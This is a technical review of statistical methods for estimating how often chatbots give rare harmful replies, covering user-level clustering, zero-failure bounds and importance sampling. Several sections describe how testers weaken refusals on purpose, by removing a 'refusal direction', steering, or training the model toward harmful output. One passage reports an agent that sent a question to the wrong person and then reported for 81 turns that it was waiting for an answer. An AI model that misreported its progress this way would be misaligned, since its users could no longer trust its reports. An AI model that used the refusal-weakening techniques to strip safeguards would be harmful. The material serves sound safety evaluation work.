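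Concentration can also make risk seem to fall over time. In the example with 1% of users at risk, the chance that the next reply is harmful, among users who haven't yet had a harmful one, drops from 10 in a million at the first reply to 3.7 in a million after 1,000 replies (our calculation). This happens because most of the high-risk users have had their first harmful reply and left the group, even though no user has become safer. A developer who saw this decline in real data could easily mistake it for evidence that long use is safe.

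### Why harmful replies cluster

Harmful replies cluster within users because the same person keeps returning with the same illness, preoccupations and stored memories. Weilnhammer and colleagues sorted their simulated conversations by how the scores changed over time and found four recurring patterns. How often each pattern occurred varied with the user's vulnerabilities and aims and with the chatbot. The simulated user's profile helped determine whether a chatbot stayed safe, gradually developed lasting problems or recovered.

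Harmful replies cluster within a conversation because each reply becomes part of the context for the next. In the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, a chatbot was 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient in the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest. Conversation length adds to the effect. Conversations in those logs had a median of 14 messages but a mean of about 82 (our calculation), so a small number of very long conversations contained much of the text.

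*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case in which an AI agent doing office work sent a question to the wrong colleague, then reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for an answer. A count of faulty turns would give 81, though they all followed from one early mistake.

Statisticians measure clustering with the intra-cluster correlation, ρ, which is 0 if replies to the same user are no more alike than replies to different users and 1 if each user's replies all have the same outcome. The usual correction is the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of replies per cluster. A clustered sample must be larger than an independent one by this factor to be equally precise. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the correction to safety benchmarks, where many prompts are variations on a template.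 With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4.

Clusters of 9,000 replies are far larger, so even a tiny correlation matters. In the example where 1% of users carry all the risk, ρ is only about 0.001, but the design effect is about 10 (our calculation). A tester would therefore need about ten times as many replies as the formula for independent replies gives.

### Signs of distress among ChatGPT's users

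Figures that OpenAI published in October 2025 allow a rough check for clustering in real traffic. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. For potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the estimates were 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages. Among 700 million weekly users, the user percentages equal about 490,000 and 1.05 million people (our calculation).

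With Chatterji and colleagues' figure of 25.7 messages per weekly user, we can calculate how many flagged messages there were for each flagged user:

| | Psychosis or mania | Heightened attachment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged messages per flagged user | 3.7 | 5.1 |
| The same, if flags fell independently | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Share of weekly users flagged | 0.07% | 0.15% |
| The same, if flags fell independently | 0.26% | 0.77% |

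The signs are concentrated in fewer people than independence would predict. The psychosis figure of 0.01% is rounded and could stand for anything from 0.005% to 0.015%, but the ratio would still be between about 1.7 and 5.9. Differences in how much people write can't explain the concentration. Even if every user sent 1,000 messages a week, independence would give only 1.05 flagged messages per flagged user for psychosis or mania and 1.16 for attachment.

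The comparison combines July usage figures from one source with October prevalence estimates from another. OpenAI doesn't say whether its "messages" include ChatGPT's replies. If they do, the number of flagged messages per flagged user doubles. OpenAI also warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve, and that its detection system has to tolerate some false positives. The same calculation isn't possible for suicide, because the 0.15% of users covers only those whose conversations had explicit indicators of potential planning or intent, while the 0.05% of messages also includes implicit indicators and suicidal thoughts in general.

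All these figures count signs of distress in users, not failures of the model, which may have answered most of the flagged messages well. They show that people in the riskiest contexts tend to be in them repeatedly, but they don't give the probability of harm in those contexts.

Multiplying the weekly shares by 52 doesn't reliably give yearly ones either. If a completely different 0.07% of a fixed group of users showed signs of psychosis or mania each week, 3.6% of the group would show them over a year. If the same people showed them every week, the yearly share would still be 0.07%. OpenAI would have to follow the same accounts over time to choose between these two cases, which differ by a factor of 52. The risk to an individual differs just as much, because someone who shows signs for one week receives far fewer replies in that state than someone who shows them all year.

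### What a test without failures can prove

A tester who sees no harmful replies in N independent trials can still calculate how high the true rate might be. If the rate is p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^N. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/N. At any higher rate, the chance of seeing none would be below 5%, so 3/N is a 95% upper bound. Kaur traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and calculates that ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 trials with no harmful replies.

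By this rule, a model that handled all 313 StrongREJECT requests acceptably could still have a harm probability of almost 1% on requests of that kind. Someone who received 9,000 replies at that rate would be practically certain to get a harmful one. Kaur uses 100,000 independent trials as an illustrative limit on how many testers can run. If none of them produced a harmful reply, the upper bound would be 3 in 100,000, which allows a per-user risk of up to 24% over 9,000 replies (our calculations).

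A tester can also apply the rule to whole users. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of users would receive a harmful reply within 9,000 replies, the tester needs about 300 simulated users who each receive 9,000 replies with none harmful, or 2.7 million replies in total. All the replies to one simulated user count as a single trial because they can depend on one another. Kaur likewise counts a hundred probes as one trial when a tester bases each on the answer to the last.

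The tester could instead assume that all replies are independent and equally risky. Keeping per-user risk below 1% then requires a harm probability below 1.1 in a million per reply, and showing this by the rule of three takes about 2.7 million replies with no harmful ones. The total is the same, but the replies no longer have to come from long relationships, so 270,000 conversations of ten turns would be enough, or 2.7 million single prompts. These are much easier to produce and judge, and the tester can run them all at once.

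A tester who samples only short conversations therefore has no evidence about long ones and relies entirely on the assumption of independence. In the earlier example, the risk was one in 10 million per reply for the first 8,000 replies and one in 10,000 after that. A test of 2.7 million early replies would find no harmful ones 76% of the time, and the tester would then report a risk per user below 1% when the true figure was 9.6%. If the test instead covered the full conversations of 300 users, about 29 of them would receive a harmful reply, and finding none would be practically impossible (our calculations). Testing more short conversations wouldn't correct the error, because they would never reach the later replies, where the risk is high.

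Clustering causes a similar error even when long conversations are no riskier than short ones. Kaur points out that it always makes a test more likely to find no harmful replies. Suppose 1% of users carry all the risk, and a tester simulates 30 users for 9,000 replies each. By our calculation, the test has a 74% chance of finding no harmful replies, compared with 7% if the same average risk applied equally to everyone. The 270,000 harmless replies would come from only 30 simulated users, probably none of them at risk.

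If none of 300 simulated users receives a harmful reply, the result bounds only the average risk across the kind of users simulated. An average below 1% could still mean that 0.9% of users face near-certain harm. To show that people with psychosis face a risk below 1%, a developer needs 300 simulated users with psychosis. If one user receives a harmful reply, the required number rises to 473, provided the tester planned for that possibility in advance. The judge also has to be extremely accurate, since one false alarm per 100,000 replies would produce 27 false flags in 2.7 million replies (our calculations).

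The strength of a clean test record also depends on what carries over between attempts. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues took published results for an AI agent that had failed all ten attempts at each of four steps in a dangerous task. They asked how many attempts the agent could make in real use before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1%. If every failure sent the agent back to the start, the answer was at least 169, counting each try at a single step as an attempt. If the agent kept its progress after a failure, the answer was only 10. A chatbot isn't working through a list of steps, but the comparison suggests caution about using tests without stored memory as evidence that a product with memory is safe.

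### The precedent of life-critical software

Engineers did the same calculation decades ago for software in aircraft and nuclear reactors. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) started from the formula 1 − (1 − p)^n, where n is the number of inputs to a program. They considered a system allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. Testers would wait an average of more than a million years to see one failure if they ran a single copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies.

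Some engineers hoped to avoid such tests by having separate teams write three versions of a program and using the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two or more fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. If the system ran once a second, its chance of failing would be about one in 100 million per hour. Butler and Finelli showed that without independence, the hourly figure could be anywhere from 0 to about 1%. They cited an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence predicted. Testing can expose a false assumption of independence when failures are common, but for very rare failures, checking the assumption would take as long as testing the whole system directly.

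Other researchers agree that this is difficult but draw somewhat different conclusions. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, argues that only "relatively modest" levels of reliability can be claimed with scientific justification. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, accepts that measurement won't always be practical but argues that it is possible in at least one meaningful case, and that engineers who only follow a standard in such a case may miss chances to reduce risk.

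Chatbots are in some ways an easier case. A target of 1% over six months is far less strict than one in a billion over ten hours. Butler and Finelli also made an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but that testers can run fast, and a chatbot that gets 50 messages a day from each user fits that description. If simulating a message and its reply took ten seconds, six months of conversation (9,000 messages) would take 25 hours, and a developer could simulate 300 such users in parallel (our calculation).

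The risk is harder to measure if it changes over time. Butler and Finelli assumed a constant failure probability and noted that without this assumption, testers would have to put the system into a random state typical of each point in the mission and test it there. For a chatbot, that state is the context a real person would have built up after, say, 8,000 replies. Running the model faster produces more replies but doesn't make the simulated history more realistic.

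## How can the chance of a rare harmful reply to a known prompt be estimated?

A tester can estimate the chance of a rare harmful reply by sampling from a less safe version of the model, in which harmful replies are common, and then correcting for the difference between the two versions. On small open models, this takes 10 to 20 times fewer replies than sampling the original model. However, the tester needs access to the model's internals, and the method has been directly checked on harmful replies only for probabilities down to about one in 10,000. To keep a heavy user's six-month risk below 1%, the probability of a harmful reply would have to be nearly a hundred times smaller.

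### The cost of plain sampling

The simplest method is to send the prompt N times and count the harmful replies. If the harm probability of the context is q, the share of harmful replies has a standard error of √(q(1 − q)/N). Dividing by q gives the relative error:

relative error = √((1 − q)/(Nq)) ≈ 1/√(Nq)

A tester who draws N replies, each with probability q of being harmful, can expect to see Nq harmful ones. The precision of the estimate depends almost entirely on that number, and a relative error of 10% takes about 100 harmful replies. The tester must therefore draw about a million replies if q is one in 10,000, and about 100 million if q is one in a million. For a probability of one in a billion, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that about 100 billion draws are needed.

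With a small sample, plain sampling mostly gives an estimate of zero. Suppose the chance of a harmful reply, q, is 10⁻⁴ and the tester draws 500 replies. The relative error is then about 450%. In 95% of such tests, no harmful reply appears. In nearly all the others, exactly one appears, and the tester's estimate is 0.2%, which is 20 times the true chance (our calculation).

### Sampling from a different model

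Importance sampling gives the tester more harmful replies to work with by drawing them from a proposal model, an altered model that produces them more often. As before, p(x | c) is the probability of reply x under the target model, and h(x; c) is the judge's verdict, 1 or 0. Write r(x | c) for the probability of the same reply under the proposal model. The harm probability is a sum over all possible replies, and multiplying and dividing each term by r(x | c) leaves it unchanged:

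q(c) = Σ_x p(x | c) h(x; c) = Σ_x r(x | c) · [p(x | c) / r(x | c)] · h(x; c)

The ratio in square brackets is the importance weight, w(x). The right-hand side is therefore the average of w(x) h(x; c) over replies drawn from the proposal model, and the tester can estimate it from N such replies:

q̂ = (1/N) Σ_i w(x_i) h(x_i; c)

Each term has an expected value of q(c), so their average is an unbiased estimate of q(c). A harmful reply that the proposal model writes 2,000 times as often as the target model counts as 1/2,000 of a harmful reply. To find the weight, the tester runs both models over the finished reply, multiplies together the probabilities that each model gave to the tokens, and divides the target's product by the proposal's.

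The estimator is unbiased only if the proposal model could write every harmful reply that the target could write. If it could never write some of them, the estimate would leave out their share of q(c), however many replies the tester drew. Angell and colleagues state a stricter condition that also covers harmless replies, but Yang and colleagues note that covering the harmful ones is enough, because harmless replies add nothing to the sum. The formula that turns scores into probabilities gives every token a probability above zero, so the condition normally holds in theory. It can fail if the software bars unlikely tokens in the proposal model but not in the target.

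The ideal proposal is the target model restricted to its harmful replies, with their relative frequencies unchanged:

r*(x | c) = p(x | c) h(x; c) / q(c)

Every reply drawn from this model would be harmful and have a weight of exactly q(c), so a single reply would give the right answer. Nobody can build the model directly, because its formula contains the unknown q(c). But a good proposal should approximate it by making harmful replies common while keeping their relative proportions the same as in the target.

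### A worked example

With q = 10⁻⁴ and 500 draws again, the tester can instead sample from a proposal model that is harmful 20% of the time. If this model makes every harmful reply 2,000 times as likely as the target does, each harmful reply has a weight of 1/2,000, or 5 × 10⁻⁴. The tester sees about 100 harmful replies, so the estimate is 100 × 5 × 10⁻⁴ / 500 = 10⁻⁴, with a relative error of about 9%. Plain sampling would need 1.25 million replies, 2,500 times as many, to achieve the same relative error (our calculations).

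Real weights are never that equal. Suppose half of the target's harmful replies comply immediately and half comply after a warning. The proposal model still replies harmfully 20% of the time, but nearly all of those replies comply immediately, and only one in 10,000 of all its replies complies after a warning. Immediate compliance then has a weight of about 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, and compliance after a warning has a weight of 0.5.

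In 95% of tests with 500 draws, no harmful reply with a warning appears, and the estimate is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, half the true value. The tester calculates an error of only 9% because the roughly 100 observed weights are all alike. In most of the remaining tests, one such reply appears and the estimate jumps to about 10⁻³, ten times too high. The true relative error is about 220%. If the proposal model gave the warning first in only one reply in a million, fifty times less often than the target does, the error would be about 2,200%, five times that of plain sampling (our calculations).

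A formula that Yang and colleagues derive separates the two sources of error. In slightly different notation,

(relative error)² = (1/N) · [(1 − s)/s + D/s]

where s is the share of the proposal model's replies that are harmful, and D is the variance of the weights of those harmful replies, divided by the square of their mean. With equal weights D is 0. In the example with the warnings it is about 500, so making the proposal model more harmful would hardly help unless the weights also became more even.

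Testers can't reliably measure D from their own draws, because they are least likely to see the replies that contribute most to it. They usually check the effective sample size, which falls when the observed weights are very unequal. But Yang and colleagues warn that it can stay high while whole groups of harmful replies are missing from the sample. The effective sample size would look perfect in 95% of the tests just described.

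Long replies make this harder because the weight is a product with one factor per token. If two models' probabilities differ by 10% at each token, always in the same direction, the weight changes by a factor of nearly 14,000 over 100 tokens (our calculation).

### Making a model less safe by a controlled amount

Angell and colleagues build their proposal models without any training. For harmful requests, they use a known technique for weakening refusals. They run the target model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and average its activations, the numbers its layers pass to one another, over each set. The difference between the two averages gives a "refusal direction". Removing the part of the activations that lies along this direction while the model writes makes it refuse much less.

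They usually remove only part of it. Removing more produces more harmful replies, but it also takes the proposal model further from the target, which makes the weights less even. Two further adjustments bring it back towards the target:

- **Mixing.** At each step, the software draws the next token from a weighted average of the two models' probabilities. If the target contributes 10% of the average, no single token can raise the weight by more than a factor of ten (our calculation).
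- **Switching.** The less safe model writes only the opening tokens, and the target model writes the rest. After the switch the two probabilities are identical, so only the opening affects the weight. This suits refusals well, because a model that has begun to comply will often carry on.

That leaves three settings to choose: how much of the refusal direction to remove, how much of the target to mix in, and when to switch. Angell and colleagues choose them with the cross-entropy method, a standard technique in rare-event simulation. They look for the settings, φ, that bring the proposal model closest to the ideal r*. The usual measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the only part of it that depends on φ is the cross-entropy:

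−Σ_x r*(x | c) log r_φ(x | c)

Since they can't sample from r*, they estimate this sum by importance sampling as well. They draw k replies under randomly chosen settings, have the judge label them, and pick the φ that minimises

L(φ) = −(1/k) Σ_i w(x_i) h(x_i; c) log r_φ(x_i | c)

Here w(x_i) compares the target with the random collection of settings that produced the replies. The formula favours settings that make the harmful replies already collected most probable, and gives most weight to replies that the target would be relatively likely to write. Other combinations of settings can be tested by rescoring the same replies, without generating new ones. For each target model, Angell and colleagues chose the settings using a tenth of the requests, then used a single proposal model for all the requests.

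### Results for harmful requests, flattery and invented facts

On the 313 StrongREJECT requests, Angell and colleagues compared estimates from 1,000 proposal replies with those from 10,000 replies drawn directly from each of their five target models. Most pairs agreed closely. They report that importance sampling matches direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and that 500 replies are enough to estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴. For each target model, the settings chosen by the cross-entropy method also gave smaller errors than the fixed steering strengths they tried. The 10- to 20-fold saving is much smaller than the 2,500-fold gain in the worked example, which assumed equal weights.

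They also tested two faults that harmless questions can bring out, sycophancy and hallucination. For each fault they used 20 leading questions, such as one that states an opinion and invites agreement, or one about the mating habits of a nonexistent tree octopus. The target models were Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They found a steering direction by comparing activations from replies that showed the fault with activations from replies that didn't. A larger model scored each new reply for coherence and the fault, and a reply counted only if both scores were at least 50 out of 100.

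Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greatest for sycophancy, the rarer fault. The method evidently isn't limited to refusals, so it may help measure the slow harm that comes from constant agreement. But Angell and colleagues had to pick questions that cause sycophancy fairly often, because on ordinary questions it was too rare for direct sampling to provide a comparison.

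The comparison itself is weak at the low end. At a true probability of 10⁻⁴, 10,000 direct draws contain one harmful reply on average, so the reference value has a relative error of about 100%. Even with 10 harmful replies in 10,000, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.8 × 10⁻³. (A footnote in the paper gives the upper limit as 1.8 × 10⁻⁴, which is a misprint, since it lies below the estimate of 10⁻³ itself.)

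Angell and colleagues also left out requests that produced no harmful reply in 10,000 direct draws. The smallest reference value is therefore 10⁻⁴, as Yang and colleagues point out. A request with a true probability of 10⁻⁵ would be included only if a draw happened to produce a harmful reply, and its reference value would then be at least ten times too high.

The published estimates extend far below the range that the comparison checked. For one request in its original wording, the estimate for Phi-4 is 5 × 10⁻¹². The figures of one in a million and one in 8 million quoted earlier for another request are also below that range. Rewording that request clearly made a harmful reply far more likely, but the exact factor is uncertain.

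Importance sampling also reproduces the judge's mistakes. In the worked example, the proposal model refuses 80% of the time and the target model almost always does, so an ordinary refusal has an average weight of about 1.25. If the judge wrongly flags one of the 400 or so refusals, the estimate rises by 0.0025, or 25 times the true value (our calculation). The tester can see which replies dominate the estimate, so having a person read the flagged replies with the largest weights would catch the most damaging false alarms, though not any harmful replies that the judge missed.

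Angell and colleagues tested only single requests. In principle, c can be any context, including months of saved conversation. The weight depends only on the tokens of the next reply, so a long history would not in itself make the weights more uneven. Extending the method to a whole conversation is harder, because the weights multiply from turn to turn.

### Checking estimates down to one in a billion

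To test an estimator on much rarer events, researchers need events whose probability they can find some other way. Yang and colleagues mainly used whether a particular token appeared in a short text by GPT-2 Small or Gemma-2, two small open models. At every step, the model's output includes the probability that this token comes next. Adding up those probabilities until the token appears or the text ends gives an unbiased estimate from every text, even if the token never appears. With about a million texts, they could determine a probability of 4 in a billion to within 1%.

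Yang and colleagues' method, Iterative Unalignment, trains the proposal model instead of steering it. The training raises the probability of the chosen token and penalises departures from the original model. When the penalty was too weak, the proposal model produced the token in only a few ways and the estimates were much too low, but with too strong a penalty the token stayed rare. They therefore adjust the penalty during training according to the effective sample size.

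For GPT-2 Small and tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, the method used on average over 800 times less computing time than plain sampling, including training. With only 128 replies per estimate, 95% of repeated estimates of probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷ were off by a factor of about 15 or less. That is imprecise, but it would be enough to tell a risk of one in a million from one in a billion.

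For more common events, training takes more computing time than it saves. When Yang and colleagues looked for three tokens in a set order, an event with a probability of 0.26%, their method took about 60 times as much computing time as plain sampling. For the rarest event of this kind, with a probability of about one in 800,000, their method reduced computing time 35-fold.

Harmful replies would be a much harder target. The training needs a signal that rises before the event happens, and it has to cover all the main ways the event can happen. The model's own output provides such a signal when the target is a token, but a judge that labels finished replies as harmful or acceptable doesn't. The closest Yang and colleagues came to a safety judge was a profanity classifier that adds up a score for each token. Their results show that importance sampling can work at the probabilities that matter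 for heavy users, but they don't yet show that it works for harmful replies.

### Extrapolating from less safe models

A tester can avoid the problem of unequal weights by using a method without weights. Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, blend the target with a less safe version, measure how often the blends comply with a harmful request, and extrapolate to the target. They call this logit path extrapolation (a logit is a token's score).

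They used Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, and a version of it with the refusal direction removed. At each step, both models score every possible next token, and the software blends the scores:

z_i(α) = α · z_i(original) + (1 − α) · z_i(less safe)

At α = 1 the blend is the original model, and at α = 0 it is the less safe one. The procedure starts at α = 0.95 and lowers α in steps of 0.05, drawing 10 replies at each step, until at least half of them comply. It then raises α again, drawing between 13 and 100 replies at each step, until none comply. Pernice and Aranguri observed that the logarithm of the compliance rate falls roughly linearly as α rises, provided the rate isn't close to 100%. They fit a line to the measured points and extend it to α = 1 to estimate the original model's compliance rate.

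Suppose 30% of replies comply at α = 0.6 and 1% at α = 0.8. The rate has fallen thirtyfold, so extending the line gives another thirtyfold fall by α = 1, to about 0.03%. If three of 100 replies had complied at α = 0.8 instead of one, the estimate would be 0.3%, nine times higher (our calculations). A real fit normally has more than two points, which makes it less sensitive to such differences but still affected by them. The stopping rule may also bias estimates upwards. If a blend complies 0.5% of the time, 100 replies will usually contain no compliant ones, and the point is dropped. When the point is kept, its measured rate is at least 1%.

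Pernice and Aranguri tested the method on 200 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful prompts. They kept the requests that the target never complied with in 100 replies and split them by whether it complied at least once in 100,000. Logit path extrapolation separated the two groups as well as plain sampling did, with up to 30 times fewer replies per request.

The score here was the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen request from the group with failures gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen one from the group without. It measures only how well the estimates rank requests, so it would be the same if every estimate were a hundred times too high. A good ranking is enough to decide which prompts need closer testing, but estimating per-user risk requires accurate probabilities.

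The straight line is an empirical pattern in one small model, and Pernice and Aranguri say it may not hold elsewhere. Importance sampling gives an unbiased estimate if its support condition holds, but an extrapolated estimate can be wrong however many replies the tester draws. If the curve bends between the last measured blend and the target, the tester cannot detect the bend from the data.

Pernice and Aranguri also report that their method clearly outperformed importance sampling. However, by their description, they used the less safe model as the proposal without the mixing, switching or choice of settings that Angell and colleagues introduced to keep the weights under control. The comparison therefore doesn't show which approach is better. Extrapolation needs only a pass-or-fail result from each blend, so a developer could in principle apply it to an entire multi-turn test. Pernice and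 Aranguri suggest this but haven't tried it.

### Sampling from a tilted distribution

Another approach is to change which replies the sampler keeps and leave the model alone. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, give each reply a score g(x) and sample from a tilted version of the model's distribution:

p_λ(x) = p(x | c) · e^(λg(x)) / Z(λ)

Increasing λ shifts probability towards higher-scoring replies, and Z(λ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the score came from a harm judge, raising λ would make harmful replies more common without changing the relative probabilities of replies with equal scores.

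The software can't draw from this distribution directly, so it repeatedly edits a reply, using a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo. At each step, it cuts the finished reply off at a random point and has the model write a new ending. If the score improves, the new version generally replaces the old one. If the score drops, the new version replaces the old one only some of the time, and less often for a larger drop. After enough steps, the replies follow the tilted distribution. Dorman and colleagues repeat this for ten strengths of tilt in each direction, then combine the results with a method from computational chemistry that estimates all the unknown Z values together and recovers the original probabilities.

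One test of the method used TinyStories-8M, a tiny model that writes children's stories, and scored each text by a reading-difficulty index and by its probability. The method found texts orders of magnitude rarer than direct sampling did, while generating about as many tokens. Many of the least readable texts repeated a syllable dozens of times, yet the model assigned them quite high probabilities.

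Yang and colleagues later ran the method on their token events, using the average log-probability of the chosen token as the score. It estimated 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ for an event with a probability of 6.2 × 10⁻⁴, and 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ for one with a probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. For three rarer events, the most likely of which had a probability of 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, the method found no occurrences in 128,000 texts, so its estimate was zero. They didn't tune the tilt to each event, so better settings might have worked for rarer events.

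Choosing a score for harmful replies would be a serious problem. If a judge gives every refusal the same score, the sampler can't use that score to detect whether an edit has brought the reply closer to compliance. Dorman and colleagues recommend using a score that rises gradually as replies get closer to the behaviour of interest. A judge that rated how firmly a model refused might work, but they didn't test that or any other measure of harm.

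Smoother guidance can also give unstable results. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo generates many replies in parallel, copying the promising ones and dropping the rest as they grow. Yang and colleagues tested a version of it on ten rare token events and found it slightly less efficient than plain sampling, because the copies soon came from only a few openings. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026), the same general approach failed to find the target event in 7.5% of runs on a story prompt, although the event's probability was 9 × 10⁻⁵, high enough to estimate easily by direct sampling.

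### What an outside auditor can use

An auditor who can't get at a model's parameters, the stored numbers that determine how it behaves, has fewer options:

| Method | What the auditor needs |
| --- | --- |
| Plain sampling | Replies only |
| Tilted sampling (Dorman and colleagues) | Replies, and a way to have the model continue a partial reply |
| Logit path extrapolation (Pernice and Aranguri) | A less safe version, and both models' scores for every token |
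| Importance sampling with steering (Angell and colleagues) | The model's parameters |
| Iterative Unalignment (Yang and colleagues) | The model's parameters, and the means to train it |

An auditor can always use plain sampling, which means generating many replies to the prompt and counting the harmful ones. This may be practical for moderately rare replies. With 100,000 replies to one prompt, the relative error is 10% at a harm probability of one in 1,000 and 32% at one in 10,000. At one in a million, the auditor would most likely see no harmful replies (our calculations).

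Dorman and colleagues say their method uses only completions, so an outside auditor could run it through a provider's standard interface. This works if the interface lets the auditor write the beginning of a reply and have the model continue it, which not every provider allows. The auditor would also need a suitable score for harm.

An auditor may also be able to use importance sampling without the model's parameters. Angell and colleagues mention altered instructions as another way to make a model less safe. The auditor could collect replies under such instructions and then find out how probable each reply is under the normal instructions. The provider would have to report the probability of text that the auditor supplies, so this wouldn't work with a service that returns only finished replies. It might be more practical for the developer to run the estimate and give the auditor the replies,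 labels and importance weights to check.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability of rare events in two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using only prompts and replies. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, they obtained probabilities of 2 to 3 in 10,000 with 3,700 queries per estimate. But the event was an excessively long output, not a harmful one, and each probability was the chance that a prompt drawn from an artificial collection of random prompts would trigger it. Eshra and colleagues caution that such figures don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use. The figures also don't give the chance that a particular prompt will produce a harmful reply.

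## How can rare failures be estimated across all the prompts users might send?

Testers can estimate the chance of a rare failure across many prompts if they first specify how often each prompt occurs. These methods can estimate probabilities as low as about one in a billion in very small models and a few in 10,000 in commercial ones. But the studies used artificial prompts, and changing the mix of prompts can change the estimate up to a hundredfold. Forecasts of the worst prompt in a whole deployment also don't measure one user's risk.

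### From one prompt to a distribution of prompts

With a known prompt c, the only chance involved is in the model's reply, and the quantity to estimate is the harm probability q(c). When the prompt is also drawn at random, the failure probability is an average over prompts. Write π(c) for the probability that the next prompt is c. Then

Q = Σ_c π(c) q(c)

The average failure rate, Q, depends on the distribution of prompts, π, as much as on the model. In Broadwater and Broadwater's test, all of Gemma's failures came from about 5% of the prompts, and its average failure rate was 0.63%. If users sent those prompts twice as often, the same model's rate would be 1.26% (our calculation). A failure rate therefore means little unless the tester also states the distribution of prompts.

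Most of the methods below need a distribution of prompts that a computer can sample from, and importance sampling also needs the exact probability of each prompt. Nobody has a formula for the probability that a user will type a given prompt into a chatbot, so researchers have mostly invented distributions that are easy to work with.

### Rare tokens in tiny models

Wu and Hilton (2024) were the first to formalize this problem for language models, in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They used three tiny models with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of prompt, each 21 to 34 tokens long. They drew most of the tokens independently at random from sets such as English words or hexadecimal characters. A "failure" occurred when the model gave one chosen token the highest probability of coming next. Decoding was greedy, so q(c) was always 0 or 1 and all the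 randomness came from the prompt.

To find the true probabilities, the researchers ran each model on 4.3 billion random prompts of each kind. They then picked 256 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ and gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model, too few for plain sampling to be of much use.

One approach was importance sampling, applied to prompts instead of replies. Wu and Hilton tried two versions. The first adjusts the token probabilities at each position separately. The second takes a random walk through whole prompts, so it can find combinations of tokens that together make a failure more likely.

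The other approach, activation extrapolation, estimates the failure rate from the model's activations on random prompts, without searching for a prompt that causes the failure. In its better version, the tester records the activations just before the output for n prompts and splits each into two uncorrelated parts. Combining every first part with every second part gives n² artificial activations, or 4.3 billion from 65,536 runs. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the chosen token. It is reliable only if the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

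Both versions of importance sampling beat activation extrapolation, which beat plain sampling. The random walk did better on the larger models, probably because their outputs depend more on how tokens interact.

Wu and Hilton still saw promise in extrapolation, because importance sampling fails if the search never finds a prompt that causes the failure. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input that gives a particular code is practically impossible, but the probability of that code is easy to calculate by treating the output as random. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) extends this idea with a method that draws no samples, though it works only for simple networks with random, untrained weights.

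These experiments were far from testing harmful chatbot replies, which may run to hundreds of tokens and answer coherent prompts. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used more natural prompts and larger models. It took templates for school mathematics problems and varied the names and numbers to produce about 100,000 problems per template. It counted a failure when the answer chosen by majority vote among several attempts was wrong.

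The failures were highly concentrated. On one template, about 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, involved problems in which a certain fraction was 2/7. The method learns which values cause failures and uses importance sampling to test them more often. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, it needed 156 times fewer model runs than uniform sampling for the same precision, the largest reduction in the study. Kim and colleagues excluded model-template combinations with too few observed failures, so the reductions apply to failures that a tester can already find. Harmful replies may be just as concentrated, but conversations have no short list of values to vary.

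### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Multilevel splitting is a method for approaching a rare failure through a series of less rare events. It needs a score g that rises as a reply gets closer to failure. The tester sets thresholds L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K, where reaching L_K counts as failure, and uses the identity

P(g ≥ L_K) = P(g ≥ L₁) · P(g ≥ L₂ | g ≥ L₁) · … · P(g ≥ L_K | g ≥ L_{K−1})

Suppose failure has a probability of one in a million and the tester works with 1,000 prompts at a time:

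1. Draw 1,000 prompts from the distribution, get a reply to each and score the replies.
2. Set the first threshold so that the 100 highest-scoring prompts pass it, and discard the other 900.
3. Copy the 100 survivors and change the copies at random until there are 1,000 prompts again. Reject any change that takes a prompt back below the threshold. A second acceptance rule keeps the prompts in the proportions they have in the original distribution.
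4. Set a higher threshold that 100 of the new prompts pass, and repeat.
5. Stop when at least 100 of the 1,000 prompts reach the failure level, and count them.

Each stage has a probability of one in ten. After six stages, the estimate is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁶

The first stage takes 1,000 replies and each later stage takes 900 new ones, for a total of 5,500. If all the prompts within a stage were independent, the relative error would be about 23%. Plain sampling would need 18.5 million replies to reach the same error (our calculations). In practice the copies resemble one another, so the real error is larger.

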